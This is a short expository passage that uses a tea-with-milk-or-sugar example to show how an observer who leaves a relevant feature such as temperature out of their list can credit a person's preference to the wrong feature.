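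Even with a well-designed question, an observer can credit the wrong feature if their list of features is incomplete. Suppose a person chooses tea with only milk over tea with only sugar because the milk has cooled it. An observer who records only sugar and milk will conclude that the person likes milk, and may serve them hot tea with extra milk when they would have preferred iced tea without any. Comparing cups at the same temperature would prevent the mistake, but the observer would first have to suspect that temperature matters.
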